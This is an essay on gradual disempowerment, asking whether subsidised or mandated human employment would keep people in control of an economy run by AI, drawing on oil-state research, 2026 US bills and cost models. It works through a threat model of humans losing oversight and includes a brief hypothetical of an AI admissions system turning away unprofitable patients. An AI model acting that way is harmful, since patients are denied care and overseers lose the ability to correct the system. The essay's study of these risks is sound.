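# Does paying to keep humans employed preserve human control over an automated economy?

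## What is being proposed, and what would count as keeping control?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in the roles that made those systems depend on them. Writers on AI risk contrast it with a sudden seizure of power by a machine, because nobody needs to plan it and each step can look sensible to the firm or ministry that takes it. One suggested remedy is to keep people in work even where a machine could do it more cheaply, either by subsidising their wages with public money or by requiring employers to hire them. Governments have long used such policies against ordinary unemployment. Using them to preserve human control is a newer idea and harder to judge, because a job can provide a wage without giving the worker any say over what the economy does.

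### Why economies and states serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that modern economies and governments give people a good deal of what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. The paper argues that they do so partly because they need people.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has hardly changed in a century. People buy most of what the economy produces, with money that most of them earned by working. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because the customer can pay, and the customer can pay because somebody pays for the customer's own work. Nobody involved has to care about the customer. If AI does the work instead, money stops going mainly to workers, and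 production shifts to serve whoever receives it.

A similar argument applies to states, because governments have needed citizens to staff their offices, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in holding that this need pushed rulers towards more inclusive institutions, and they add that it also led to mass schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse an order. They give rentier states as an example of weaker dependence. These states live on oil or similar income, so they can listen less to the people they would otherwise have to tax. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and automated its police would need its citizens even less than an oil state does.

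In this account, competition drives the change. A firm that insists on close human supervision is slower and more expensive than a rival that does not. Employers pay payroll taxes on people and must meet safety rules for them, while AI systems carry few such costs. Firms and students stop investing in skills that they expect machines to have soon. States face similar pressure from other states. People also cannot count on one social system, such as government, to rescue another, such as the economy, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying.

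No economy has ever run without human labour, so the argument has to rest on theory and historical comparison. Dependence on people's labour is plainly not enough by itself to give them a say, since slave economies depended entirely on the labour of people who had almost none. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states and economies that relied on people have still stripped them of rights and committed genocide. They claim only that this reliance left people some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. On this view, dependence gave people a minimum of influence, often a small one, which AI could remove.

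### Explicit and implicit control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people control these systems. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting, choosing one product over another, boycotting a company or going on strike. Implicit control is the influence people have without trying, because firms and states cannot function without their work and so must keep them fed, trained and more or less willing. They suspect that implicit control matters more. It is also easy to overlook, because nobody has seen a society without it.

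Explicit and implicit control overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers' labor. Purchases require income, which for most people means wages. Votes depend on work less directly, though a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or service risks less by ignoring how they voted. Replacing workers with AI therefore removes implicit control and indirectly weakens explicit control.

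Meaningful control here means people's ability to change what the economy does, even against the wishes of those who own or run the machines. People who receive everything they want from generous machine owners do not have this control, because they could not stop the owners from changing their minds. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or grow richer through shares or public transfers but shape less and less of what the economy does. Such a society would look very successful if judged by household income, so income is a poor test of whether people have kept control.

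A high employment rate would not show that people had kept control either. Suppose an AI system handles admissions for a chain of hospitals and begins to turn away patients whose treatment loses money, and the owners are content with this. The staff have meaningful control if they can stop it, by overruling the system or by refusing to work until it changes. Citizens have it if they can elect a government that the owners must obey. If neither the staff nor citizens can change what the system does, they lack control however many people the hospitals employ.

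### A remedy in one line

Kulveit and colleagues list several measures to limit the influence of AI, including progressive taxes on AI revenue. The taxes are meant partly to redistribute money and partly "to subsidize human participation in key sectors". They give no further detail about the subsidy, such as the sectors, the rate, or the work that subsidised people would do. They also list rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions, which in practice would oblige some organisations to keep a person in a post. They expect measures of this kind to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they warn elsewhere that relying on the state to repair the economy leaves people more dependent on the state.

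The argument leading up to this line is that people have influence because others need them, but a subsidy only pays for their presence. If hospitals could run without their clerks and keep them only because the treasury covers their wages, nobody needs the clerks. A subsidy might still restore some influence, but somebody would have to design it to do so, for instance by having it fund posts that carry real authority over the machines.

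### The instruments

Four kinds of policy could put the idea into practice.

A wage subsidy is public money paid to an employer or worker for each person employed. One example is the Work Opportunity Tax Credit, a hiring credit that the US Congress created in 1996. For most eligible groups, such as people on food assistance, an employer could subtract up to 40% of the first $6,000 of a new worker's wages from its tax bill. As a response to AI, a wage subsidy makes a person cheaper compared with a machine but leaves the choice to the employer.

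Under short-time work, the state pays part of the wages of staff whose hours are cut, so that the employer does not dismiss them. Germany's *Kurzarbeit* replaces 60% of the net pay a worker loses, or 67% for parents, and it covered about six million workers in April 2020. The scheme assumes that the work will come back, which was reasonable in a pandemic but is unlikely for a task that AI has taken over.

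An employment quota requires a firm to employ a minimum number or share of people, or to have a person in a given role. German employers with at least 20 jobs, for example, must fill 5% of them with severely disabled people or pay a levy. The cost of a quota falls on employers and their customers and does not appear in the public budget.

Under a job guarantee, the state offers a paid job to anyone who wants one. India's rural employment law of 2005, for example, promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. The state, rather than a private employer, decides what the work is. This matters for control because people in guaranteed jobs may be planting trees or caring for the old while automated firms operate without them.

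### What Americans proposed in 2026

The proposal closest to simply paying to keep humans employed is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in the US House in August 2026. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office, the bill would tax large AI companies to fund a new Work Protection Administration. The agency would create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care through grants to cities, unions, nonprofits and other bodies. Casar's office argues that the tax would also help cancel the tax advantage a company now gains when it automates a job, which would make automation more expensive.

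The bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) would charge a company the larger of two amounts: 2% of the value of its tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. Those rates would apply while unemployment is at 5% or less and increase as it rises above that. Representative Sara Jacobs, a co-sponsor, said that workers deserve "job security and a share of those profits", which is a claim about income and security.

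Representative Ayanna Pressley first introduced her resolution for a federal job guarantee in February 2021, well before the present alarm about AI and jobs, and reintroduced it in September 2026. Her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) bases the case on the civil rights movement, full employment and racial and gender income gaps. Every adult would have an enforceable right to a job with benefits and union protections. The federal government would pay for the programme and local communities would run it. Others made the link to AI. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) tied the resolution to forecasts of job losses and gave its minimum wage as $25 an hour. The one argument about power from Pressley's office is that a guaranteed job would press low-wage employers to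 pay more, because their workers could leave for it.

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, makes the most direct case for jobs over cash in *On AI* (2026). He objects to universal basic income and to "AI dividends" paid equally to everyone. He argues that such plans neglect the dignity and social connection people find in work, and would probably crowd out spending on job creation. Full employment, he adds, sustains wage growth and "worker power". His precedent is the New Deal of the 1930s. Advisers told President Roosevelt that sending cheques to the unemployed could cost much less than running work programmes, but he chose the programmes anyway. Sperling notes that men who joined one of them, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. This is good evidence that the work helped the men who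 did it, but we can learn little from it about whether they gained any control over the economy.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax technology companies to fund training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements from Kelly's office, includes one from Teamsters president Sean O'Brien, who praises the bill's attention to the dignity of work and its aim of "putting working people at the table" when employers bring in AI. O'Brien's argument comes closer than the other supporters' to control in the sense used here, but being "at the table" could mean that workers can veto an employer's plans or only comment on them.

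Research organisations have mostly framed the problem as one of economic security. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above*, published in June 2026, sorts policies into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts", with the stated aim of supporting workers and strengthening economic security. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan proposes insurance to protect workers from disruption caused by AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* starts from the premise that workers should get help now, even though the scale of job losses is uncertain.

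Other measures before Congress do not aim to keep people employed. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and to make the public part-owners by handing out shares, as Osmonbekov reports. She also describes a tax credit, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, worth 30% of what a company spends on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. That credit rewards companies for retraining their staff rather than for keeping them.

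When advocates of job programmes talk about power, they mostly mean power over pay and conditions. A programme could meet its sponsors' standards by giving workers that power, raising their incomes or giving them a sense of purpose, and still leave them unable to change what automated firms do.

### Employment at the end of 2026

US employment totals do not show mass replacement by AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, while payrolls were flat, with a loss of 6,000 jobs in the month. The rate fell as the labour force shrank from 171.5 to 170.5 million over the year; the number of people with jobs also slipped, from 163.8 to 163.6 million. The evidence on young workers is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records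 of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. They call this finding descriptive, not causal; the gap narrows once they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly takes over human tasks; employment held steady or grew where it mostly helps the worker. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined US unemployment from June to August 2026 and found no significant rise among recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Both studies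 can be right, since a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes one in a shop lowers employment in the exposed occupation without adding to unemployment.

The November figures also show a weakness in tying a jobs programme to the unemployment rate, as Casar's bill does. With unemployment at 4.0%, the tax would stay at its lowest level. The rate counts only people who are looking for work, so if AI led people to give up looking, the rate, and with it the tax, might not rise. The figures don't prove that this is happening, because retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force. But a policy meant to prevent the loss of human work would work better if it were tied to how many people have jobs, and which jobs they have.

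### Four links

For employment policy to preserve meaningful control, four things have to be true together.

The policy must produce additional jobs, meaning jobs that exist only because of it. An employer who collects a subsidy for staff it would have kept anyway has added none, however many workers are enrolled in the programme.

The jobs must have a function, meaning that somebody is worse off when the worker stays at home; otherwise they are make-work.

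The function must give the worker oversight or bargaining power. Human oversight means that a person checks what an automated system does and has the knowledge and authority to stop or change it. Bargaining power is the loss that workers can impose on others by stopping work, compared with the loss they bear themselves. A nurse can have bargaining power without authority over any machine. Many useful jobs offer neither oversight nor bargaining power. For example, visitors to a public park enjoy the gardener's work, but no company would change its plans if the gardener stopped working.

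The policy must last, because control that ends with the next budget is not worth much. If AI keeps getting cheaper, the case for paying people instead will look weaker every year to whoever writes the budget.

A weakness in any one link reduces the final result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that of 100 subsidised jobs, 30 are additional, 15 of those have a function, and 5 of those 15 carry oversight or bargaining power. The treasury would be paying for 100 jobs, of which only 5 bear on control. Counting jobs can also understate human control, since five people who can shut down a power grid may matter more than five million who cannot shut down anything.

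Nearly all the evidence on these links comes from economies in which most workers still produce more than they cost. Some of it will apply poorly to an automated economy. A hiring credit today persuades employers who were already close to hiring, and there may be no such employers left where AI does the same job for a tenth of the wage. Findings about how people behave are more likely to hold, because the price of computing has less effect on whether someone stays alert while monitoring a system that is nearly always right, or whether workers strike when they fear for their jobs.

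## Why would having a job give people power?

A job can give people power in four ways. Workers can stop working, the state depends on their taxes, those inside an institution can refuse to carry out an order, and all can choose where to spend their wages. A wage subsidy pays people without making anyone need their work, so how much of this power it can preserve depends on how much comes from the pay.

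### Withdrawing work

Borretti's *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* describes work as a kind of veto. Factory workers can halt production, truck drivers can halt much of the economy, and police can stand aside while a protest brings down a government.

Being paid does not give a worker this veto. Borretti imagines a future in which AI makes most goods and people earn good money in jobs where customers want a human, such as podcaster, fitness instructor or personal chef. He argues that nothing would happen if all the podcasters went on strike. That isn't true of some of the other jobs he has in mind, which include nursing and child care. A strike by childcare workers would keep parents at home within a day. But if nobody needed the parents' work either, the strike would have little effect on the economy.

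Suppose a worker produces output worth 80 a day for an employer and earns 50, and nobody else can do the work. If the worker strikes for a day, the employer loses 80 in output but saves 50 in wages, a net loss of 30. The worker loses 50 in pay.

Some years later an AI system can do the same work for 15 a day, and the state pays 40 of the worker's daily wage of 50 to keep the worker in the job. The employer pays the other 10, which is less than the AI would cost, so it keeps the worker on. When the worker strikes, the employer switches to the AI and pays 15 instead of 10, so the strike costs it 5 a day. The state saves 40 a day, and the worker still loses 50. Together, the employer and the state are 35 better off for every day the strike lasts.

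The worker does the same work for the same pay in both cases. What has changed is the replacement cost, meaning what the employer would have to pay to get that output from AI. In general, a day's strike costs the employer the value of the lost output or the replacement cost, whichever is smaller, minus the part of the wage that the employer pays itself. If V is the value of the output, R the replacement cost, w the wage and s the subsidy, then

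employer's loss = min(V, R) − (w − s).

Subtracting the state's saving, s, from the employer's loss gives the combined loss to the employer and the state, min(V, R) − w. This does not depend on the subsidy, because each extra unit of subsidy makes a strike cost the employer one unit more and saves the state one unit more. If the state paid the whole wage of 50, a strike would cost the employer 15 and save the state 50. A subsidy can give workers some leverage over their employer, though never more than the replacement cost, and it also gives the state a financial reason to let the strike continue.

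The rule assumes that the AI can take over immediately. If installing it takes six weeks, workers keep most of their leverage for those six weeks. The rule also leaves out harm to third parties, which can matter more than the employer's loss. When ambulance crews strike, for example, the danger to patients puts pressure on the government. Neither installation delays nor harm to third parties gives subsidised workers much leverage. A subsidy meant to prevent replacement by AI is needed only where AI is already cheaper, and those jobs probably already have a working substitute that would protect both the employer and third parties such as patients during a strike.

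Workers also need to be organised to use their leverage. Borretti argues that a group has power if it can coordinate and can also either fight or withhold work. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they could seldom use this leverage because they were poor, scattered and illiterate. Borretti acknowledges that his account has trouble explaining why rich countries did not become less democratic as most of their workers moved into services. He answers that services make up about 80% of the French economy, but the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country, so office workers benefit from the leverage of truck drivers and dockers. He does not much like this answer because it is hard to falsify. A country could look perfectly democratic until AI replaced the last truck driver. If he is right, though, which jobs stay human matters more than how many do, and a subsidy spread evenly across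 the workforce would mostly pay for jobs with little leverage.

### Taxes, refusals and spending

Taxes on labour are the largest source of government revenue (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*). A government that depends on them needs people's goodwill, because tax collection relies mostly on people paying without being forced to.

Subsidised workers pay taxes, but the state does not depend on them for revenue. Suppose the worker in the example pays 10 a day in tax. When the employer paid the whole wage, the state was 10 a day better off. Under the subsidy, it pays out 40 and gets 10 back, so it would save 30 if the job disappeared, less any unemployment benefit it then owed. Workers have power as taxpayers only if somebody wants their work enough to pay for it with money that did not come from the state.

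Paying tax may still change how people behave. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) describes a field experiment by Paler with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia. Villagers monitored public officials more after a treatment built around taxation, but not after one built around a windfall. Subsidised workers who see tax deducted from each payslip might also watch the government more closely. Pay alone could have that effect, but it would give workers a motive to complain without making the government depend on them.

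Government jobs also give people the power to resist the government. Police and soldiers can disobey orders, and Kulveit and colleagues add that a government cannot do too much harm to the people it recruits them from. Civil servants can resist more mildly by using their judgement when they apply the rules. A properly controlled AI system would not object on grounds of conscience or build its own power base, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this to attract governments that want tighter control.

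Paying people does not protect their power to refuse orders, and it can weaken it. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) cites research suggesting that oil-funded governments spend heavily to buy the loyalty of their armed forces. The power to refuse depends on whether the order can go ahead without the person. Suppose an official has to sign every eviction notice. If a computer system can issue the notice anyway, a refusal causes a delay at most. But if the law makes an unsigned notice void, the official can stop the eviction, even though the system could do all the paperwork. The law can make a person necessary where the market would not. This is a reason to tie public money to posts with legal authority, although a government that dislikes the refusals can try to change the law.

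Spending is the one source of workers' power that might depend on pay alone, since a boycott hurts a company even when its customers live on subsidised wages. But Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that people living on public payments gain no leverage over whoever funds them. Suppose the state taxes an AI company 40 and gives the money to a worker, who spends it on the company's products. The company gets its 40 back, but it has to supply 40 worth of goods to earn it. Without the tax, it would have kept the 40 and could have used its capacity for something else, so it has no reason to fear losing the customer. Leicht allows that money might circulate at a different speed without the payments, but he thinks governments could correct this more easily through interest rates and taxes.

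His argument is about the economy as a whole, and individual firms may have different interests. A grocery chain that sells to subsidised workers and pays little of the tax would lose out if the scheme ended, so it might lobby to keep it. Subsidised workers can also influence what companies make for them, as long as several companies compete for their custom, but they would have just as much influence if the money came as a cash grant.

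### What happens when people lose their leverage

People who lose their leverage might still keep some of what they won with it. Leicht describes three views of what would follow if AI did nearly all the work. He thinks that outcome is some way off and may not happen, but he takes it seriously because leading AI developers say they are aiming for it.

On the "thin veneer" view, democratic institutions and welfare rest entirely on leverage. Governments and owners granted rights because people could otherwise strike or revolt, and they would stop honouring those rights once the threats were empty. Having jobs would not protect people if those jobs made up a shrinking part of the economy. Leicht writes that some advocates of automation would leave people with work that is "closer to a feel-good channel for welfare payments" than to an exchange of useful work for wages. If the thin-veneer view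 is right, a subsidised job is only as secure as a welfare payment, because both last only as long as the payer wants to continue.

The opposite view, "deep utopia", is that people basically want to look after each other but scarcity holds them back. Leicht finds it in the writing of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and argues that we should automate all jobs. The reasoning is that societies have given away more of their income as they grew richer, and AI should make a good life cheap to provide. If this is correct, people don't need subsidised jobs for income because cash payments would be enough, though the payments would give them comfort without control.

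Leicht doubts that a good life would become so cheap. He observes that a coal miner's standard of living in 1900 would cost little today, but nobody can buy it because the goods and services on sale have changed. But he accepts the historical trend, and notes that redistribution kept growing even after armies became smaller and more technical, which should have made governments less dependent on ordinary people. That growth is hard to explain if only leverage matters.

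Leicht himself holds a third view, the "thick veneer". Institutions can outlast the leverage that helped create them, because people keep believing in them for a while. Those beliefs depend on shared experience. Most people work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help. If a small group came to own everything that mattered and the rest lived on transfers, the owners would gradually stop seeing the others as people like themselves. A political dispute would then lead to cuts, and the people who lost out would have no way to reverse them. Leicht thinks that even very cheap support would be at risk. He points to the United States cutting foreign aid, which cost little and had large reported benefits.

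Subsidised jobs look most useful if this third view is correct. They would keep more people sharing the experience of work, which might slow the loss of sympathy while a country found better protection. This would only work while the owners and the workers themselves thought of the jobs as real work. Listing the cost of keeping people busy in a budget every year could add to the resentment that Leicht fears. He wants incentives that keep human roles vital in areas where AI is slower to improve, and human checks only where a person adds something, rather than blanket subsidies. In a footnote he separates welfare-like jobs from those where customers insist on a human, which could give workers real leverage. Between the two he places jobs that people keep because AI is being used for more valuable tasks. Those workers' power depends on how much it would cost to replace them, as in the strike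 example.

### States that live on oil

Rentier states, whose governments don't need much of their people's tax money, are the closest thing to a test of these ideas. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) uses Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, in which foreigners pay for a resource, the money goes directly to the government, and only a few people take part in producing it. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* extends the theory of rentier states to governments and companies with powerful AI, and calls this "the intelligence curse".

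Ross distinguishes three ways such income could weaken democracy. The government can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can spend on patronage to keep them content. And it can use its money to stop independent groups from forming, such as business associations that might press for rights. It can also pay for stronger security forces.

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy and controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier score. A one-standard-deviation rise in oil exports relative to the size of the economy was associated with a 0.49-point fall in the democracy score over five years. For a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, the predicted fall was 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which Ross suggests is because farming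 employs more people and brings the state less money. This fits the idea that governments listen to people whose work they need, but it cannot separate the effect of jobs from that of revenue.

The predicted effect was much smaller for richer countries. A new oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per head were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Ross saw no harm to democracy from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. He also reported in a footnote that the effect of oil lost statistical significance when he used fixed effects, a method that in practice compares each country with itself over time. This removes the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history, that might explain both the oil exports and the lack of democracy.

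Haber and Menaldo (2011) used this weakness to challenge the theory in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They argued that earlier studies covered too few years and mistook old differences between countries for an effect of resources. They instead followed countries through time, with data going back as far as 1800. Among 53 states that relied on resources, they judged that only eight showed the pattern the theory predicts. In 19 others, democracy and resource income tended to rise together, and the remaining 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no general resource curse.

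Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and agreed with them about most of the period. Until the 1970s they found no strong evidence that oil held democracy back, but from about 1980 they found that it clearly did, even with fixed effects. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. Afterwards, those without it did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo studied the oil countries in isolation. Many of these countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved much further.

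They attribute the change to producing countries nationalising the oil industry, because foreign companies had kept most of the profits until then. By one estimate they cite, nationalisation raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They admit they lack the data to prove that nationalisation caused the change. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the date chosen for the break. With a break in 1980, a rise of one standard deviation in oil income lowered the democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years; with a break in 1984, the score fell by 4.7 points.

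Andersen, Hamang and Ross later studied what happens when oil money declines, following 36 countries past their peak year of production. Fifteen years after the peak, the countries' democracy scores were on average about nine percentage points higher than the trend among oil producers would suggest. Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. This is better evidence than a comparison of Kuwait with Denmark, because the scores showed no upward trend before the peak. Some other event could still have coincided with the peaks, and the researchers are careful about claiming a cause.

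Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, write that scholars have reached no consensus on whether the curse exists, though they see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that Guyana's huge recent oil discovery has not transformed its politics as the theory would predict. The disagreement is partly due to measurement problems. The theory concerns how much of a government's income comes from sources other than tax, and *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* reports that poor data have plagued the research. Ross's 2015 review cites a combined analysis of 29 studies that found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. He concludes that oil helps autocracies survive, but that studies of its effect on existing democracies disagree.

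The evidence therefore suggests that money that doesn't depend on citizens seems to help rulers whom citizens already can't control. Writers on AI often express a broader worry, but it is much less certain that such money would undermine an established democracy. Irwin and colleagues exaggerate when they say that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oil has made Saudi Arabia far richer than it would otherwise be, but its people still cannot vote out their government. That makes it a better warning about AI, because it shows that a state can provide a good income without giving people control.

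If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, it also matters who collects the money, because oil held back democracy once governments, rather than foreign companies, received the profits. A state that paid for millions of jobs by taxing a few AI companies would come to resemble a rentier state, because it would no longer need taxes from the people whose jobs it funded.

### Power without a job

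The strongest objection is that many people have political power without working. Pensioners vote, join organisations and have time to attend meetings. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2005 to move part of Social Security, the public pension system, into private accounts, older Americans, who had no work to withdraw, and their lobby group AARP helped defeat the plan before Congress voted on it. Borretti, who expects AI to leave people powerless, lists a similar objection first among the reasons he might be wrong. He thinks retired people are the most powerful group in every Western country, because those who have the jobs and the guns don't want chaos.

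The objection shows that a person can have power without a job, but not that a whole population could have power if nobody needed its work. Pensioners' votes count because officials carry out the result and soldiers accept it, and most of those officials and soldiers have parents on a pension. Workers also expect to grow old, so they have a selfish reason to defend pensions. Owners of automated companies don't expect to hold subsidised jobs themselves, so they have no such reason to defend them.

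Shareholders are another group who have power without working. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if wages vanish, income will go to people who own capital, and that if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, people could tax it at more than 50%. It says a few people are far more likely to end up with extreme power than everyone is to lose it. Most people would still lose meaningful control in that case. The tax would help only if the majority could still make the owners pay, which is in doubt. Leicht sees the same problem with giving everyone a share of the world's computing power. He asks what would stop someone from taking the shares away if people had nothing else to bargain with.

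Norway has both a large oil income and a secure democracy, but Norwegians still staff the hospitals, police and tax offices, and they still pay taxes on their wages. Norway shows that democratic institutions can withstand a large income from elsewhere while the state still needs its people. Nobody has tested whether those institutions could withstand it if the state no longer needed them.

If votes and organisations are enough to protect people, they don't need subsidised jobs as a source of power. But if votes count only because the state needs people's work, jobs that nobody needs will not make them count. Subsidised jobs might still help people organise, because a workplace brings together people who would otherwise not meet, and they can discuss elections there as well as strikes. But a union hall or a local club can do the same without depending on an employer or the treasury to pay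 its members' wages.

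## How large would the subsidy have to be as AI gets cheaper?

An employer that cares only about profit will keep a worker as long as the worker costs it no more, after the subsidy, than AI would for equally good work. Let w be what the employer pays for an hour of the worker's time, s the subsidy and R the replacement cost, as in the strike example. Let q be how much more the employer values an hour of the worker's output than the same amount of AI output. It is positive if customers like dealing with a person and negative if AI makes fewer mistakes. The employer keeps the worker if

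w − s ≤ R + q,

so the smallest subsidy that works is w − R − q. The table applies this to a wage of $30 an hour, equal quality (q = 0) and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Replacement cost per hour | Smallest subsidy per hour | Share of the wage | Yearly cost per job | Yearly cost of 10 million jobs | Yearly cost of 50 million jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | 33% | $20,000 | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
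| $5 | $25 | 83% | $50,000 | $500 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| $0.50 | $29.50 | 98% | $59,000 | $590 billion | $2.95 trillion |

Korinek and Juelfs (2022) calculated in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that paying every American $1,000 a month would use up almost all US federal revenue. Those payments would total about $4 trillion a year. Subsidizing fifty million jobs, a little under a third of US employment, would take about three-quarters of that sum at a replacement cost of $0.50. The net cost would be lower, because the workers would pay tax on their wages and claim fewer benefits. But the table assumes that the government knows the replacement cost of every job and pays no more than it must. A single national rate would overpay many employers, including some who would have kept their staff anyway.

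Most of the increase in each job's hourly subsidy comes early. When the replacement cost falls from $20 to $5, the subsidy rises by $15, but a further fall to $0.50 adds only $4.50. After that, the budget grows mainly because more jobs need the subsidy. If machine costs halve every two years, a pace Korinek and Juelfs consider, a replacement cost of $20 would reach $5 in four years and $0.50 in under eleven.

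If AI's work is only as good as the worker's, the subsidy never has to exceed the wage, but it can have to if AI's work is better. If a worker earns $30 an hour, and AI costs $0.50 an hour and produces output worth $3 an hour more, the employer needs a subsidy of $32.50 an hour to keep the worker. The subsidy exceeds the wage because even an unpaid worker would leave the employer $2.50 an hour worse off than using AI.

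The smallest subsidy that keeps a worker employed also gives the worker no bargaining power. It leaves the employer indifferent between the worker and AI, so if AI can take over at once, a strike costs the employer nothing.

A subsidy that makes people as cheap as AI may not save their jobs either. Fofanah's *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside 300 people. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, its arrival raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points. When it cost as much as a person, firms stopped dismissing people to make way for it, yet unemployment rose by 9.2 points, because AI applicants found openings immediately and won many of them. Fofanah closed the price gap by making AI more expensive, which gave firms less reason to expand, whereas a wage subsidy would make people cheaper, so firms might grow and hire more of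 them. The simulation uses invented parameters and fixed wages, so its figures are not forecasts, but it suggests that people could still lose jobs to AI applicants when they cost no more to hire.

### Wages when machines can do any job

The table keeps the wage at $30 while AI gets cheaper, but without a subsidy the wage would fall. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models where it would settle in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as the ability to do every kind of useful work with computing power (compute). He assumes that every task takes a finite amount of compute, perhaps a little for bookkeeping and a huge amount for comforting a patient, and that the world's stock of compute grows without limit.

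Suppose an hour of bookkeeping takes one unit of compute. Employing a bookkeeper frees that unit for something else, such as designing drugs. If a unit of compute produces $12 of output there, nobody will pay the bookkeeper more than $12 an hour. In general, once AI competes with workers in everything they can do,

wage = A × C,

where A is the output from one unit of compute and C is the compute it takes to match the worker at whichever of their tasks is hardest for machines.

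When AI does some of every kind of work, total output is A(Q + H), where Q is all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to match the whole workforce, and A is output per unit of compute. Workers receive A × H, so their share of income is H/(Q + H). That share tends to zero because Q keeps growing and H does not. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that the economy's computers perform about 10²¹ now and might reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run. At the higher estimate for the brain, ten billion people would supply 10²⁸, far less than the long-run figure for computers.

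Wages do not fall to zero in this model, because compute always has other uses. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market must pay them at least that much. Wages could still fall sharply for workers with particular skills. If he is right, a replacement cost of $0.50 might describe some occupations but not the average one.

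Whether a permanent subsidy would be affordable depends on its aim. Keeping replaced workers at their old wage costs a fixed amount per worker while output keeps growing, so the total cost shrinks as a share of GDP. Keeping labour's share of income near today's 60% costs far more, because the subsidy would eventually have to supply almost all of that 60%, at the expense of whoever owns the compute. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find a similar contrast in a model where a tax on workers who help to build AI supports the workers it replaces. The tax rate has to keep rising to maintain the replaced workers' share of GDP, but if the aim is only to maintain their old level of consumption, the rate has to rise at first and can fall later as AI improves.

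An automated economy could be rich enough to pay people $30 an hour indefinitely, but its government would come to resemble a rentier state.

Restrepo's model also predicts which jobs people would keep. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, and suggests energy, logistics, decision-making and policing as examples. AI eventually takes on all such work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. He calls other work supplementary, and some of it may stay entirely human because compute is more valuable elsewhere. His examples include hospitality, crafts, customer support and judging court cases. The paper presents this only as a possibility, although Fortune (2026) reported it as an argument that most human work won't be automated.

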